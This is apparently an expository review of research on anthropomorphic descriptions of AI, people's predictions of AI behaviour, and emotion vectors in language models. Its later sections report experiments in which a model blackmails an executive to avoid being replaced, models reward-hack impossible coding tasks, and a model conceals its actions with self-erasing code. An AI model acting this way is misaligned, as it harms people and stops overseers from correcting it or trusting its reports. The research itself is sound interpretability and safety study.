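Even a word that directly suggests goodwill may have little effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. These labels roughly match the distinction between trust and reliance. The choice of label made no clear difference to how much participants blamed the AI in three scenarios (3.50 against 3.52 out of 5), how confident they would feel using it, or whether they intended to use it.

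People who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that AI in cars cares about our well-being, which appears to be the effect critics fear. However, they had read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some may simply have been repeating this. The label also made the technology seem slightly easier to learn, but this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and was one of eight that the researchers checked.

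### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that human-like descriptions have no effect and the scattered positive results are due to chance. The blame result comes from 122 students, and the larger experiments mostly found no effect.

If the blame result is real, it may depend on what people were judging. The students in Petersen and Almor's study judged the accident that the wording described. Hou and colleagues also asked about blame, and found moderate evidence that wording made no difference to the AI's share of it (a Bayes factor of 7.3). But their participants read general articles and then judged new cases, most of which described a person using an AI system. Any effect of wording would have had to carry over from an article about language models to, for example, a restaurant chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours. Human-like wording in a report of an accident may affect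 the blame for that accident without changing people's general view of AI.

The content of a description probably matters more than its length. Reading seven or eight pages had no clear effect, while reading one paragraph about Dr. A.I. seemed to have some. The Corion experiments found that explicitly describing an assistant as autonomous slightly raised perceived threat, but replacing "processes" with "thinks" gives readers no new information about what the system can do.

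People's existing beliefs could matter too. Petersen and Almor expected wording to influence inexperienced people more, because they have no other picture of how AI works. They point to earlier research in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when the description called it "Paul" and said it waited "patiently" during lunch, while a similar experiment with technology students found no such effect. The participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had no technical training, but 89% had used a chatbot. By 2026, a few verbs in an article may have little effect on people who have talked with ChatGPT themselves.

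### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Critics also worry that vivid stories about AI escaping human control distract people from current harms, such as biased decisions and false information. This worry is about the content of public writing more than its choice of verbs, and researchers have tested it on a much larger scale.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read nothing, while others read five headlines with short introductions about either AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits. Two of the experiments asked participants to rate AI's capability to cause catastrophe, and the catastrophe headlines raised these ratings by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

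Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were instead 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group in that experiment also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

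People can evidently worry about two things at once, but institutions may find this harder. A research funder that spends more on preventing catastrophe may have less to spend on studying bias, even if nobody has stopped caring about bias. Freire and colleagues similarly think these results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. They also say the role of human-like language in this still needs research.

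### Years of films, news and chatbots

All these researchers measured opinions soon after people read something. The critics mostly worry about a lifetime of exposure, which could have a much larger effect or none at all. Suppose one article with human-like wording raises someone's fear of AI by 0.02 points. An experiment with 815 people would be too small to detect that, yet a hundred such articles would raise it by 2 points if the effects added up and never faded. If each effect faded within a day, the fear of someone who read one article a week would return to its original level before the next one.

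Past exposure may also hide an effect in experiments. Most adults have seen films about rebellious machines and read about "artificial intelligence", a name that attributes a human quality to software. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts blame popular culture for polarising views of AI. One says that superintelligence stories are easy to talk about but aren't necessarily the greatest risk. If such stories have already shaped people's opinions, a few pages of plain prose won't undo that, and the two groups in Hou and colleagues' experiment would have similar opinions even though language had strongly influenced them.

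Surveys over several years don't settle the question either. In the AIMS surveys, belief in sentient AI stayed flat while fear of harm from AI grew. But AI systems also became more capable in those years, which gave people reasons to worry more that were unrelated to human-like descriptions.

A news site could run a better test by showing a random half of its readers articles that avoid human-like descriptions of AI for a year, then surveying all its readers. Even then, both groups would still see human-like AI in films and talk to chatbots that write "I think".

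## How well people predict AI behaviour by assuming it is like them

People's opinions about AI can be wrong even if an article's wording hardly changes them. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare what people expect an AI system to do with what it does. They usually show participants some of the system's behaviour, ask them to predict more of it, and check the predictions against a record of what the system did. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that many researchers also pay for accurate answers, which gives participants a reason to think about their predictions. The most useful experiments also ask people to predict what a human will do on the same task, because otherwise a low score might only mean that behaviour on the task is hard to predict.

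### Watching a spaceship land

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, made this comparison with lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. First, 119 students played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers had picked recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

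The students guessed correctly about 68% of the time for the human and 59% for the AI. The gap was similar among the half who didn't know who was flying, so the label "AI" can't be the cause. The difference in flying style probably explains it. People tended to steady the ship in the centre and then come down, while the AI tended to go outside the flags and slide the ship back along the ground. A student who expected human flying could easily have mistaken a good approach by the AI for a bad one.

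A student who answered "success" every time would have scored slightly better than 59%, because 60% of the landings succeeded. The students also wrongly thought they had predicted the AI as well as they had predicted the human. Those who were better at landing the ship were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate, which is worrying for anyone who plans to have skilled workers supervise an AI that does their job differently.

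This AI was a small neural network that had learned a single game. People are better at predicting some other systems. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that people can often predict when an AI will misclassify an image, although some mistakes still surprise them.

### From one answer to the next

Language models are harder to judge because people use them for too many things to test. Users try a few questions and guess how the model will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step the "human generalization function". They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), which is how likely someone thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*.

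The researchers collected 18,972 such guesses, using questions from 79 test categories that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most random pairs of questions they didn't change it, much as people wouldn't usually judge a colleague's arithmetic by the colleague's knowledge of sitcoms. When they did, they often gave reasons that would make sense if the model were a person. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

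Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether this reasoning works better for humans than for language models. They used 585 pairs of questions on school chemistry and logical deduction, and didn't tell participants whether each answer came from a person or an AI. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy when the answers came from people, but the relationship was much less clear when they came from language models. The researchers say a general conclusion would require repeating the test with more tasks and more people.

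Their main analysis covers far more questions, but it uses a program trained on participants' answers to stand in for the participants. They compared the program's predictions with the real answers of eight language models, scoring the match from 0 to 1. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 matched the predictions best, at 0.569. For users who would want to be 99% sure because a mistake would be very serious, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. The best score in that case was only 0.392, so GPT-4 seems to have lost its advantage rather than become clearly worse than the others.

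A more capable model could serve people worse if they assume its abilities are like a person's. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, and a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user might correctly use the first model only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. The same user would probably trust the second with all three subjects, because people who know advanced calculus also know basic calculus, and would then get a wrong answer to every basic calculus question.

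Real models had gaps like this. Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but do badly at recognising examples of it. A teacher would reasonably expect a student who gave the right definition to recognise a metaphor.

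### Hard for people, hard for ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied one human assumption in detail, that whatever people find difficult is difficult for AI too. They call this "human projection" and express it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, people judge the AI correctly, and if λ is 1, they assume it struggles with the same things they do.

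Projection also affects what people learn from a mistake. In an invented example, a weak student fails an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 80% of the time, while a strong student fails them 2% and 50% of the time. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy problem, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail the hard one. Failing the easy problem is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability, as long as the student finds the same problems easy as everyone else does.

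Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of both the problems people found easy and those they found hard, so a mistake on an easy problem revealed no more about its ability than a mistake on a hard one.

The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on such problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, so each extra 10 percentage points of difficulty lowered a person's chance of success by 10 points. The drop for ChatGPT was close to zero. Participants lowered their estimates by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than people, but underestimated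 how large the difference was. One of the researchers told the podcast Colloquy that people overestimated AI on the easier problems and underestimated it on the harder ones.

After seeing ChatGPT's answer to one problem, participants also lowered their expectations more if it had failed an easy problem and raised them more if it had solved a hard one.

In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose either a human or an AI to solve problems from two groups. Humans solved 78% of the first group and 23% of the second, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 choices with feedback, participants had to assign ten problems from each group. The best plan was to give the first group to humans and the second to the AI, which would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average. For some participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does, and 34% of them assigned it all 20 problems.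 For others, it was an anonymous "black box", and only 15% did so. Among participants with the human-like AI, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% of those with the black box.

This suggests that a human-like design can make people worse at noticing what an AI can't do. The evidence is modest, since each group had fewer than 60 people and the second difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). The mistake also had minor consequences in this study, because giving everything to the AI would still get 13.2 problems right, but it could do far more harm in a hospital.

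Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Only some of the answers could have come from a person who misunderstood the question. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, but advice on baby food would be bizarre.

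Trust fell 75% more after the bizarre mistakes than after the understandable ones. When participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% chose the chatbot after bizarre mistakes, compared with 49% after understandable ones. Fewer of them later used it (1.3% against 3.3%), although that is only about 6 people against 15. Dewey was usually helpful, so parents who left because of one bizarre answer may have lost a good source of advice, even though an answer about baby food would have been a good reason to leave a human adviser.

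### Whether newer experiments agree

The closest thing to a replication had mixed results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

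The average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as mistakes increased. Bids were slightly lower after mistakes on easy diagrams than after mistakes on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but this difference could be due to chance. However, participants expected AI in general to be less useful to them after mistakes on easy diagrams than after mistakes on hard ones (*p* = 0.036). Projection may therefore have affected what people thought of AI without clearly affecting what they would pay for it.

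This doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux, because participants here saw ten results in order of difficulty and could easily notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams, whereas those in the mathematics experiment saw one result. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool that fails in unhuman ways as long as they can see the pattern. For example, nobody is surprised that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

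Seeing more evidence doesn't always improve people's predictions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

The models in the 2024 papers are also long out of date, and newer ones may find different things difficult. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that people and AI do so in content moderation, so assuming that AI is like us could work well there. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI generalises from one task to another are still badly wrong, because AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking. The experiments' findings about people will probably hold for longer than their findings about GPT-3.5. People start by assuming that AI finds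 the same things difficult as humans do, and whether this misleads them depends on the system.

### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people can predict how an AI will make decisions for them when the right choice depends on what the person wants. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made choices in nine economic problems, with real money at stake. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot told to choose on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. Participants didn't know that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows six of the problems.

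| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance to get 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

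(In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, but both earn less if neither cooperates.)

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this by dividing the prediction's distance from the human choice by the sum of its distances from the human choice and the AI's choice. A score of 1 means people predicted the AI perfectly, and 0 means they predicted the average human choice. For the gift from 100 tokens, the prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human choice and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, so the score is 4.4 / 21.7, or 0.20. This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08.

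Even these low scores can overstate how accurate the predictions were. On the first bet, people expected GPT-4o to bet more than humans did, but it bet much less. The score was still 0.15, which wrongly suggests that they had at least some idea of how it differed from them. In the other eight problems, they got the direction of the difference right but greatly underestimated its size.

Nobody could have predicted GPT-4o's choices by assuming it had a single personality, such as a kind or a cold one. It was more generous than people when giving gifts, but it almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

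People also expected the AI to share their own tastes. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more, even though everyone was predicting the same chatbot. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a tenth problem that they had not faced themselves, so the effect wasn't just due to remembering their earlier answers.

In September 2025, the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of the chatbot's. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much better. For the gift from 100 tokens, the average prediction missed by about 4 tokens, compared with 17 for predictions about GPT-4o. Projection seems to cause smaller errors with people because people are fairly similar to one another, as Yudkowsky's warning about imagining yourself as the machine would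 suggest.

People who used AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than those who used it less, and projected about as much. However, participants did not see GPT-4o make any choices before they made their predictions, so the experiment measures their starting assumptions and not how well they would learn. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, and a model that reasons might choose differently. The predictions usually matched three other models from that period just as poorly, but in a few cases they matched fairly well.

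People who overestimate how similar an AI is to them are too willing to let it decide for them. In a simple model, He and colleagues show that improving the AI can then leave someone worse off. Suppose that the harm from a decision is the square of its distance from what the person would want, and that the person notices only a fifth of the AI's real distance. Deciding alone causes an average harm of 16. If the AI's choices are 21 units away, they seem 4.2 away, so the person expects a harm of about 17.6 and decides alone. After an update, the AI's choices are 19 units away and seem 3.8 away. The person now expects a harm of 14.4, so they hand over the decision and suffer a real harm of 361. The numbers are invented, but it is easy to imagine an AI improving enough to win people's trust before it deserves it.

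### When assuming intentions helped

The 2026 preprint *Predicting the Machine* reports a case in which thinking of an AI in more human terms made people better at predicting it. Its two experiments used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and everyone gets an equal share, so the group does best if everybody contributes, but each player is tempted to keep their money and still take a share of what the others put in.

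In the first experiment, 794 people played repeated rounds with human or AI players. They made larger errors when predicting the AI players' behaviour, and these errors were consistently in one direction. Norms of cooperation also influenced them less when they played with AI. In the second experiment, with 314 people, some participants read a description of the AI as having intentions and others read a mechanical description. The description with intentions substantially reduced prediction errors and led people to treat the AI players more like human ones.

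The researchers compared participants' predictions with what the AI players did, and found that reading about the players' intentions made the first predictions more accurate. It did not help participants learn faster from later rounds. This limit matters because the first predictions improve only if the description fits the system. If the AI players had contributed at random, a description of their intentions would presumably have made the first predictions worse.

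This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, in which people made better decisions about an anonymous black box than about a human-like AI with a name. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests how both results could be right.

### Goals without human abilities

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, you use the laws of physics, as you would for a falling stone. With the design stance, you assume it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. With the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what beliefs and goals it should have, given its situation and purpose, and expect it to do whatever serves those goals.

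Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits or code, but anyone who knows chess can assume that it wants to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. The prediction can be right even if the computer, like Deep Blue, doesn't enjoy chess or think about it as a person does.

Treating an AI as if it had goals is therefore different from treating it as if it were you. In the public goods game, people were told that the AI players had intentions, which may have led them to expect purposeful play. In the mathematics experiment, the human-like design seems to have encouraged people to assume human strengths and weaknesses. It gave them no useful information about goals, since any solver is trying to get the answer right. This explanation fits both results, but the experiments differed in many other ways. Researchers could test it directly by describing the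 same AI's goals and abilities separately and measuring which description improves predictions.

Two other papers support the idea that language models are predictable in Dennett's sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that beliefs inferred from some of a model's responses can predict its actions elsewhere, and do so better for more capable models. A statistical program made those predictions, so they show that the pattern exists but don't show that people can see it. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' decisions are consistent with maximising something, like those of the rational agents in economics textbooks, but that models reach their decisions differently from humans.

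The main difficulty is identifying the AI's goal. Someone who assumed that GPT-4o wanted to earn tokens for its user without taking big risks would have predicted its answers to several of He and colleagues' problems quite well. The first bet returns on average only 5% more than the stake and the second 25% more, so this goal would favour a small bet and then a larger one. It would also favour refusing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But it gives no reason to hand half of the user's money to a stranger. It is also easy to find a goal that fits once the answers are known.

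An AI's description of itself is also a poor guide to its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements of it, including how much they flatter users and how often they cheat to get a high score. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. The average behaviour of other models was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.53. Knowing how other chatbots behave may therefore be more useful for predicting what an unfamiliar one will do than asking it or imagining being it.

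### Predictions based on emotion

These experiments concern what AI systems can do or what they choose. No participants had to predict what a system that seemed angry, friendly or afraid would do next. Experiments of that kind seem to be rare, so there is little direct evidence on how often people are right when they expect an angry chatbot to retaliate or a warm one to protect them.

The results for ability and choice are a reason for caution, but they don't show that predictions based on emotion would fail too. How hard people find a maths problem was a poor guide to how well ChatGPT would do on it, because the two had no need to match. Emotional language might be a better guide to a language model's behaviour, since emotion representations inside the model can affect what it does.

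Researchers could test this with the same method. They could show participants the start of many conversations in which an AI agent handles refunds, some with an irritated reply from the agent and some with a calm one, and pay them to predict whether the agent goes on to grant each refund. Other participants would predict what human clerks do in the same situations. If people predicted the clerks well and the agent badly, emotional intuitions would have the same problem as intuitions about difficulty. The test should include conversations in which the agent politely refuses a refund the customer is owed.

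## Emotion concepts inside language models and their effect on behaviour

An irritated reply would help people predict an AI agent's next action if something inside the model caused both. Language models could have learned such a connection from stories and emails, where people who sound angry often go on to act angrily. The main evidence that they did comes from experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

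### How training on text could produce human patterns

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a persona selection model, in which the assistant is one of many characters a model learned to write in pre-training. Developers tell this character to be helpful and honest, but they can't cover every situation, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. An assistant could then act desperate near a deadline even though nobody trained it to.

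Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from training that had much wider effects than expected. Models trained to answer simple coding requests with insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that the training makes the assistant more like the kind of person who would write such code, who might be malicious. The effect disappears if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of obedience. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

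The character doesn't have to resemble a real person. One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers started another Claude model's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for a dangerous AI in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000 as a bad role model for this reason. If they are right, a model could behave like HAL partly because people have written so much about HAL.

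The theory also suggests that a language model might act resentfully without the brain circuits for resentment, so the argument that an overworked AI won't want revenge because it lacks them may be wrong. If the model represents the assistant as a human-like character that people have mistreated, it might also write that character as resentful, and the character might sabotage its developer's work. This is a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues say that in their experience Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

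The assistant character may not explain everything the model does. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a probability question (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text rather than write the assistant's reply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't the assistant's, which wouldn't happen if the model were a perfectly neutral story-writing program. This could mean that the model has preferences of its own, or only that the character's traits affect everything the model writes.

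### From emotion words to emotion vectors

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a series of layers, each of which produces thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that went with particular emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out their procedure in enough detail to follow:

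1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had Claude write stories in which a character feels each emotion. The stories did not name the emotion. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic for each word, there were 205,200 stories.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged this over each story, starting at the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to become clear, and then over all the stories for each emotion.
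3. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common.
4. They recorded the activity for emotionally neutral conversations, found the main ways in which it varied, and removed enough of these from each emotion's pattern to account for half of the neutral variation. This was meant to take out differences in grammar and subject matter.

Each word's emotion vector is the average activity for stories about that emotion minus the average for all the stories. In an invented example with only two numbers, the stories about desperation average (5, 4) and all the stories together average (5, 1), so the "desperate" vector is (0, 3). The first number is high in every story, so the subtraction removes it.

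To measure how active the vector (0, 3) is in a new passage, researchers multiply each of the passage's numbers by the matching number in the vector and add the results. A passage with activity (6, 3) scores 6 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9, and one with (6, 1) scores 3. To steer the model, they add some of the vector to its activity while it is running. Adding half of the vector changes (6, 1) to (6, 2.5), and the model continues writing from the changed activity. Subtracting the vector lowers the score instead.

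### Whether the vectors have anything to do with emotion

The procedure produces a vector for any list of words, so the researchers had to check that these vectors meant something. In one check, a user tells Claude how much Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) they have taken and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose in the prompt to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude replied and the "calm" vector became less active. Frightened language can't explain this change, because only the dose differed between versions.

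The researchers also compared the vectors with human ratings of emotion words. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or energetic they are). Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, for example, but terror has much higher arousal. The direction along which the vectors differed most accounted for about 27% of their variation and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The next direction accounted for about 14% and correlated with arousal at 0.66, although nobody had given the model either scale.

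This shows that the model has learned how emotions relate to one another, which a person could also learn from a psychology textbook without feeling those emotions or acting on them. A test of the model's preferences gave more direct evidence about behaviour. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being "trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. It tended to choose the activities that activated pleasant emotion vectors. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, the model would choose an activity over one it had liked equally about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15% of the time after a loss of 303.

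### Blackmail under a deadline

In the best-known experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

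The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read desperate emails from other people, such as the executive begging a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again when the model reasoned about its own situation, with only seven minutes left. It peaked as the model chose blackmail and returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

That could be a coincidence, so the researchers steered the model to see whether its behaviour changed. The table combines their results with the rates that Goldenberg and Gross report from the study.

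| Change to internal activity | Result |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" and less "calm" | Blackmail rose from 22% to 72% |
| Less "desperate" and more "calm" | Blackmail fell to 0% |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model told the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

Much of this is what people would expect from a human employee. A desperate person takes risks that a calm one doesn't, nervousness can hold someone back, and an enraged person may give up an advantage to hurt somebody. The model gave up its leverage when it exposed the affair. A safety test that counted only blackmail would have recorded very strong anger as an improvement, even though the exposure harmed the executive.

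The results may seem more predictable now than they would have beforehand. Nobody appears to have asked people to predict the results from the emotion words, and some people could easily have guessed that a less nervous assistant would behave better.

### Cheating without sounding desperate

Another set of experiments used programming tasks that could not be completed honestly. In one, Claude had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow. After more failures, it noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general. AI researchers call this "reward hacking", getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

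The "desperate" vector became more active with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with this vector raised the rate of cheating on a set of similar tasks from about 5% to about 70%, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

The model's writing depended on which vector the researchers changed. When they reduced "calm", it cheated more and its reasoning included outbursts in capital letters, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some runs the reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. Someone reading only the text would have worried about the outbursts but could easily have trusted the methodical reasoning.

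Researchers can measure a model's vector for an emotion concept such as "desperate" and use it to predict what the model will do, even when its tone gives no sign of that emotion. The word is less useful to ordinary users because they see only the replies.

### Where the comparison with a person fails

The emotion vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors reflect the widow's emotions and may go back to reflecting the assistant's when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in the vectors, whereas a person can stay angry for hours.

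The vectors also don't show whose emotion they represent. The same "desperate" vector responded to both the executive's emails and Alex's own situation. If activity in the vector were enough for feeling, Claude would feel the desperation of every character it reads about, which few people would accept. These experiments don't show that Claude feels anything.

Even when the emotion does seem to belong to the assistant, its target or consequences may not be what people expect. When a user asked for help keeping young, low-income customers with "high-spending behavior" engaged, the "angry" vector was active while Claude reasoned about why the request was harmful. A model that reacts to exploitation with something like anger may be safer than one that reacts with enthusiasm, although this measurement would alarm people who think an angry AI is dangerous.

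Results from a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, cast further doubt on the usual association of pleasant emotions with safety. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) highlights an experiment from Anthropic's report on the model. Steering with pleasant emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions while carrying out tasks, while steering with unpleasant ones made it pause and reason. Confident people raise similar worries, but few users would be alarmed by an agent because it seemed too happy.

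### Emotions or situations

Peiris has a more basic objection to the emotion labels. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector extracted from stories about desperation might represent the situation desperate people are in, such as having few options and little time. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford University, likewise describes emotions as a compact vocabulary for situations as well as feelings. On this view, the model has learned what usually happens when someone runs out of options, and the "desperate" vector picks up part of that pattern because the researchers looked for it with an emotion word.

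In one episode from the report on Mythos Preview, the model was trying to prove something that couldn't be proved. Its "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. After a brief spike of doubt, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris finds this odd for a functional emotion, because the model had achieved nothing, but not for a representation of the situation, which would change as soon as the model had something to present. However, people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so the episode isn't decisive.

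The sequence of results in the reward hacking experiments also fits both views. The "desperate" vector might fall after a successful cheat because something like relief has set in, or because the model is no longer out of options.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Breaking Bad*. They had models write stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, without using emotional words or mentioning cheating. They used the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story as a vector for a task going badly. They checked the vector by telling each model that its code had failed its tests for the *N*th time and that the tests had taken *M* seconds. The vector became more active as the number of failures rose, up to about ten, but did not respond in the same way to the number of seconds, so it was not just reacting to larger numbers.

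They then gave Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, a programming task whose tests contradicted each other, so the honest response was to report that the task was impossible. The instructions told the model not to change the tests. Without steering, it cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the going-badly vector cut this to 39%, a bigger reduction than subtracting the desperation vector achieved. On another task, adding the going-badly vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

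This favours Peiris's view, because a vector built from situations worked better than one built from an emotion. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their vector into parts, the part connected with mood reduced cheating the most. Stories about tasks going badly probably suggest how the characters feel even when they don't name the feelings, just as stories about desperate people describe desperate situations. It may be impossible to separate emotion from situation completely in a model that learned both from human writing.

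Goldenberg and Gross reach a similar conclusion from research on the brain. Studies combining hundreds of brain scanning experiments found no consistent region or pattern for each emotion, and the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think a single, consistent "afraid" vector looks more like the concept of fear than like fear itself. But averaging over thousands of stories gives one vector per emotion however much the stories vary, so the consistency may come partly from the averaging, which weakens the comparison.

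The choice between the two views matters most for behaviour that involves no obvious emotion. In two of the episodes Peiris discusses, Mythos Preview hid what it had done, once with code that erased itself and once by making a result look less suspiciously precise. Anthropic describes internal features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but doesn't report the activity of the emotion vectors. If their activity didn't change, a company that monitored only desperation would have missed some of the most worrying behaviour in the report. Peiris suggests measuring them, which Anthropic could do with tools it already has.

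### How artificial steering is

Adding an emotion vector puts a model into a state that ordinary text might never produce, so some of the results could be damage rather than emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a much simpler experiment in which pushing a model towards joy left its writing fluent, while pushing it towards anger produced garbled profanity that would teach researchers little about angry behaviour.

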